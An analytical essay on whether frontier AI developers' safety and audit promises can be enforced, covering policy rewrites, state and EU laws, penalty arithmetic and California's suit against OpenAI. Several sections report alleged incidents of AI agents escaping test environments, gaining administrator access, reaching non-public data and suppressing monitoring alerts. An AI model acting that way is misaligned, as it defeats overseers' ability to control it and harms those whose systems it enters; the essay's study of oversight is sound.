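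### The test applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

The table applies these questions to Anthropic's policy of February 2026 and to the rewrite that OpenAI announced the following August.

| Question | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it allow what the old text forbade? | Yes, continued development without adequate safeguards in some situations | Depends on the new text; OpenAI describes its safeguards as becoming tougher |
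| Advance notice? | No; Anthropic published the policy on the day it took effect | Yes, of the plan to rewrite |
| Comparison of versions? | Partial | Depends on the new text |
| Reasons? | Yes, in detail | Yes, in brief |
| Outside review first? | The policy does not require it | Not stated |
| Was the old rule about to apply? | Possibly | Yes |

Anthropic explains the reasons for its policy changes better than the other developers do, but its comparison of the old and new policies is incomplete. The announcement discusses at length why the company restructured the policy but never uses the word "pause". Readers had to work out from the policy itself that the best-known promise, to pause, was gone. Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety roadmap, a list of goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each former goal in its original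 wording, with its target date and outcome. The company could do the same for its hard commitments.

Anthropic's rules require its board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they do not require outside review or a notice period. The timing of the change was awkward because Anthropic had written two weeks earlier that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it had already published the kind of risk report that crossing this threshold would have required, so the old rule was not clearly about to force a pause. On this evidence, the change was a retreat from the promise to pause, though Anthropic defended it openly.

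OpenAI's timing looks worse at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra on 7 August because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days later, saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. That is a good reason to write more detailed rules for such models, but it would be a poor reason to loosen the thresholds.

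OpenAI then declared in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold under the Preparedness Framework and needed stronger safeguards. This counts in OpenAI's favour because it applied the threshold to Astra without changing the threshold first. Whether the rewritten framework weakens OpenAI's commitment depends on what it requires of the next model as capable as Astra, and on whether it keeps the exception for a rival's release.

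## What makes an audit promise enforceable

Developers can usually rewrite a voluntary safety promise because nobody outside has the power to hold them to the old text. A promise becomes enforceable when four conditions hold:

1. The duty is definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the company broke it.
2. Someone has a legal right to act on a breach.
3. That person has a way to find out about it.
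4. The penalty costs the company more than it gained.

The last two conditions depend on each other. If a company gains G by breaking a promise, and has a probability p of paying a penalty F, the penalty deters it only if

p × F > G.

If a developer saves $10 million by skipping an audit and has a 20% chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make skipping unprofitable. The enforcer can also raise the chance of punishment, for example by requiring the developer to submit every audit report, so that a missing report is obvious.

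The White House Accord imposes a loosely worded duty but has none of the other features that make an audit promise enforceable. Its signatories agreed to partner with an evaluator, but nobody has a right to sue, the reports stay with the company's own board, and there is no penalty for breaking the agreement. Amodei's and Altman's pledges are more specific about access but give outsiders no more power to enforce them.

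### Duties to be audited and duties to publish

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with laws that rely on developers' own documents. When a law requires only publication, outsiders can often check only that the document exists, whereas an auditor compares it with the developer's conduct.

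| Law or bill | Main duty | Who audits or evaluates | Start | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit of compliance with it | An independent third party that the developer hires | False statements banned from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | State attorney general | $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No audit duty | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
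| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | No audit duty | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk | The developer; the European Commission can appoint experts | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
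| EU Code of Practice | Have outsiders evaluate such models, with exceptions | An independent evaluator that the developer finds | August 2025, for companies that sign | European Commission, through the AI Act | None of its own |
| FRONTIER Act | Have an outside body judge whether safety measures are good enough | An independent organisation | A bill before Congress in September 2026 | Not settled until Congress passes a text | Not settled |

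The Illinois, California and New York laws cover very few companies. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the main duties in all three apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws also cover only extreme harm. Illinois and California define a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York sets the casualty threshold at 100 people.

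The Illinois audit shares two weaknesses with voluntary reviews. The developer hires the auditor, and the auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote. The law does require the framework to cover certain subjects, but a company could address each one with a weak commitment. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists ten subjects, including how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and how it handles the risks of using its models internally.

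Legal summaries of the act differ on whether officials will see the full audit results. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted summary. Hunton describes the officials' version as summarised and redacted too. The difference affects how useful the audits will be, because an attorney general can't act on a finding that the company has redacted.

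TechNet, an industry group, objected that an Illinois bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Later amendments clarified the qualifications auditors need. TechNet is right about the lack of standards, but checking whether a company ran a promised test requires little subjective judgement.

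The objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to decide whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Two competent auditors could easily disagree on that judgement. OpenAI supports the audit provision but has not endorsed the whole bill.

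Two California bills from 2025 deal mainly with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. Neither bill would require developers to hire an auditor, so AB 1405 would matter most alongside a law that does, like the one in Illinois.

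Europe's AI Act requires an evaluation but does not require an outsider to carry it out. The Code of Practice adds that requirement for companies that sign it. It excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or one that looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exemption is better than OpenAI's "when available and feasible" because the developer has to show that it searched. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show another way that it complies with the act.

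The American laws may also change before Illinois' first audits. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Mondaq, and Congress could still override the state laws. Companies can also challenge publication requirements in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A law that requires a confidential audit report to be sent to a regulator is less open to that complaint.

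### A framework too vague to enforce

SB 53 makes a company's safety framework close to a legal duty, because a large developer can face a penalty for not following its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law in this way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and has said it has no definitive way to measure the ability.

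Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that OpenAI appeared to be calling its own criteria ambiguous when it should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it first. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how a law can fail the first condition even when it has an enforcer and a penalty. If a safeguard is required only when a model has an ability that nobody can measure, an attorney general will struggle to prove that it was required. There is no known penalty under SB 53 for the release.

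A company also decides which document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A penalty for departing from "the framework" may therefore not apply to the policy most outsiders read.

### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

No general law requires a company to promise outside audits. But if a company tells the public that audits take place, consumer protection law requires that statement to be true. To enforce this, an authority has to identify a public statement, show that it did not match the facts, and show that it was likely to mislead people about something that mattered. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

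How enforceable an audit promise is depends heavily on its wording. "Independent evaluators test every model before release" becomes false when one model is released untested, while "We will work toward independent testing" is almost impossible to disprove. Altman's "we will do the same" falls between the two because it concerns the future. An authority would probably have to show that he did not mean it when he wrote it, or that OpenAI later claimed to have done more than it had. OpenAI's more cautious wording in November is much safer for the company.

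The same reasoning could apply to the White House Accord. Nobody can sue a signatory under the Accord for failing to hire an auditor, but a signatory could face a deception claim if it falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has imposed audits this way before. In 2012 Facebook settled the agency's charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the settlement. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because an outside assessor approved Facebook's privacy controls in 2017, a year before the public learned how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data.

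An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, which does not establish that any of them broke the law. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order, and violating that order can lead to large fines. Outsiders can only ask the FTC to act, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center did in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (October 2024), which concerned OpenAI's use of personal data, among other things.

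State law now addresses false safety statements more directly. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois will ban similar misrepresentations from January 2027, a year before it requires audits.

A company can also make its promise to a public authority. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributes this account to Politico. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it needed Bonta's approval. The agreement meets the second condition in a way the accord does not, though an internal committee cannot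 replace an outside auditor.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot. In one of these cases, Florida's attorney general named Altman personally as a defendant (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

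The state makes its first claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that:

- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in secure environments, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage;
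- it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- it had put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own systems. OpenAI did not promise an outside audit in any of the four assurances. But if the state wins on them, other authorities could use the same argument against a false claim that an audit took place.

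The state's second claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so a company that had made no promises could face it too.

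SB 53 is not one of the two laws on the title page of the complaint. The state could still rely on it, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. It might leave SB 53 aside because that law is concerned with risks on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face attack caused far less harm. On the other hand, SB 53's penalty for failing to follow a published framework can reach $1 million, which is 400 times the $2,500 that California seeks for each violation.

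California is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through the alleged practices, and a court order to stop those practices. The order would force OpenAI to install monitoring and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has handed over. Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September. The state says that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and would continue to do so (*California sues OpenAI over hacking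 risks*, 2026). A judge could settle this fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with OpenAI's responses.

In the state's inquiry, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Invited evaluators had published detailed accounts of particular incidents but not this total. IBTimes UK rightly adds that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

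Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems broke into places they should not have. That doesn't show that OpenAI's assurances were true, though it may be a reason to investigate the other companies too. OpenAI's stronger argument is about what it did afterwards. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), Pusateri pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. These steps could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they came after the assurances that the state calls misleading.

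Nothing in the suit has yet been proved. The state has made allegations, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### What the penalties add up to

California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. A company with a turnover of $40 billion a year takes in that much in less than three minutes. The table compares this total with the highest penalties under other laws, using the same turnover and treating every incident as a violation. The comparison is illustrative because most of the 80 incidents might not violate these laws.

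| Basis | Calculation | Total | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's suit, one defendant | 80 × $2,500 | $200,000 | 0.0005% |
| California's suit, both named defendants | 80 × $2,500 × 2 | $400,000 | 0.001% |
| SB 53 | 80 × $1 million | $80 million | 0.2% |
| Illinois SB 315 | 80 × $3 million | $240 million | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 3% |

The court could instead count a violation each time a customer received a misleading statement. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. At the maximum of $2,500 each, 480,000 violations would total $1.2 billion, though the judge could set a lower amount. OpenAI could also argue that many incidents had nothing to do with anything it told customers, or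 that one repeated statement is a single violation.

A more realistic calculation compares the penalty for one missed audit with the cost of that audit. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their second level of audit at $1 million or more, so Illinois' maximum penalty of $3 million may deter a company from skipping an audit just to save the fee. However, Latham & Watkins reports a higher penalty for repeat violations, so the penalty for a first offence would be below that maximum.

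A company that fears what the auditor will find has much more at stake. At an annual turnover of $40 billion, a week's delay that reduced that week's revenue by only 1% would cost about $7.7 million. Even if punishment were certain, the company would lose less by paying a $3 million penalty than by accepting the delay. Under the EU's maximum penalty of $1.2 billion, even a 1% chance of punishment would mean an expected loss of $12 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

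An order to change practices may matter more than any of these sums. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor every experimental agent, the company would have to pay for the monitoring and might have to postpone tests until the monitoring worked. If it disobeyed, it could be held in contempt of court. The judge could also require an outside examiner to report to the court on compliance, and OpenAI could not dismiss the examiner or edit the report. California may not have asked for such an examiner, but this arrangement would give an evaluator powers that no developer has so far granted voluntarily.

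Such an order needs expert supervision because judges do not know how to monitor AI agents. Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A state with only a few such specialists would still depend heavily on outside evaluators.

### Contracts, money and insiders

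Private parties can enforce some promises without waiting for a prosecutor. An evaluator with a contract could sue if the company withheld the access it had agreed to give, but none is known to have done so. The evaluator would struggle to show a large financial loss and would probably never be invited back. The public normally can't sue over a contract between two other parties. A better contract would set a fixed payment for each refusal of access and allow the evaluator to announce the refusal. The payment could go to a common fund so that the evaluator wouldn't profit from a dispute.

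Customers can enforce an audit promise by withholding money. A bank or government department could make a yearly outside audit a condition of buying a model, with a right to cancel if the report did not arrive. According to National Law Review, the Illinois law is likely to change vendor contracts and buyers' pre-purchase checks. No large customer is known to have cancelled a contract over a missing safety audit. Because no frontier developer has a full audit to offer yet, a customer who insisted on one could not get it by switching developers. Large buyers could overcome this by giving developers a common deadline.

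Insurers can refuse to cover a developer that won't be audited, or charge it more. They could also make a payout depend on whether the developer had told the truth about its controls. In 2025, however, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, which is cheaper for them than assessing those risks. No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost its cover for refusing an audit, and the largest developers might manage without insurance for a time.

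Investors who lost money because of a false statement could sue under securities law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act as well. In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases did not concern safety, but a false claim that an independent evaluator had approved a model could matter just as much to investors, especially if the company had to withdraw the model once the truth came out. However, investors can sue only if the deception cost them money, and secrecy about a danger that mainly threatens other people may cost them nothing.

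Shareholders can also sue directors, on the company's behalf, for ignoring a serious risk. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed such a case against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. No judgment of this kind is known over AI safety, but the Boeing case gives more force to the board committee described in the White House Accord, because a bad audit report that the committee ignored would be evidence that the directors knew about the risk. This could also tempt a company to ask for a gentler report.

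Employees are often the only people who know that a promise has been broken, so whistleblower law mainly helps with the third condition. Workers who face retaliation may be able to sue their employer. The Illinois law bans retaliation and requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels. According to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, staff will also be able to use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, and the state's Department of Justice has publicly invited anyone with information to come forward.

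SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the matter, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR or Apollo Research about a broken monitor may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the state. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, legislators could make embedded evaluation much more useful by protecting reports to embedded evaluators too, with limits on sharing trade secrets.

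### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be sued over its safety promises, its lawyers will advise it to make fewer of them and to disclose less about its failures. California's suit supports this objection because it draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. The state would have had much less evidence against a rival that had published nothing. SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because a more ambitious framework contains more commitments that a developer could break.

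Legislators can answer part of the objection by making audits compulsory. A developer covered by the Illinois law cannot avoid the yearly audit by withdrawing its promise. The law also binds its competitors, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Their support is limited evidence that they welcome strict enforcement, because the penalties are low and the audits don't start until 2028. A company could still write a framework that is easy to follow, so the law should also set minimum content for the tests or require a separate opinion on whether the framework is adequate.

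If a company would withdraw a promise as soon as someone could enforce it, the promise was worth less than it seemed. If OpenAI had said in 2023 that it "hoped" to give Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, the promise would have been weaker, but the public would have known more accurately how committed the company was. This argument is weaker for disclosures, because outsiders lose real information when a company stops reporting incidents.

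Lawmakers could protect that information by punishing concealment much more severely than a promptly reported incident. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a start. An attorney general could also agree not to base a penalty solely on a voluntary report, while keeping the right to act on evidence from other sources.

OpenAI's conduct since the summer offers some evidence both for and against the view that legal risk discourages disclosure. On 16 September, after Bonta had announced his investigation, the company still published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Mint reports. But California says OpenAI then withheld most of what the state asked for, and under the terms agreed with Apollo Research in November, OpenAI can decline to attest to what its employees say. It has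 a reason to decline, because it could face legal consequences for a false attestation.
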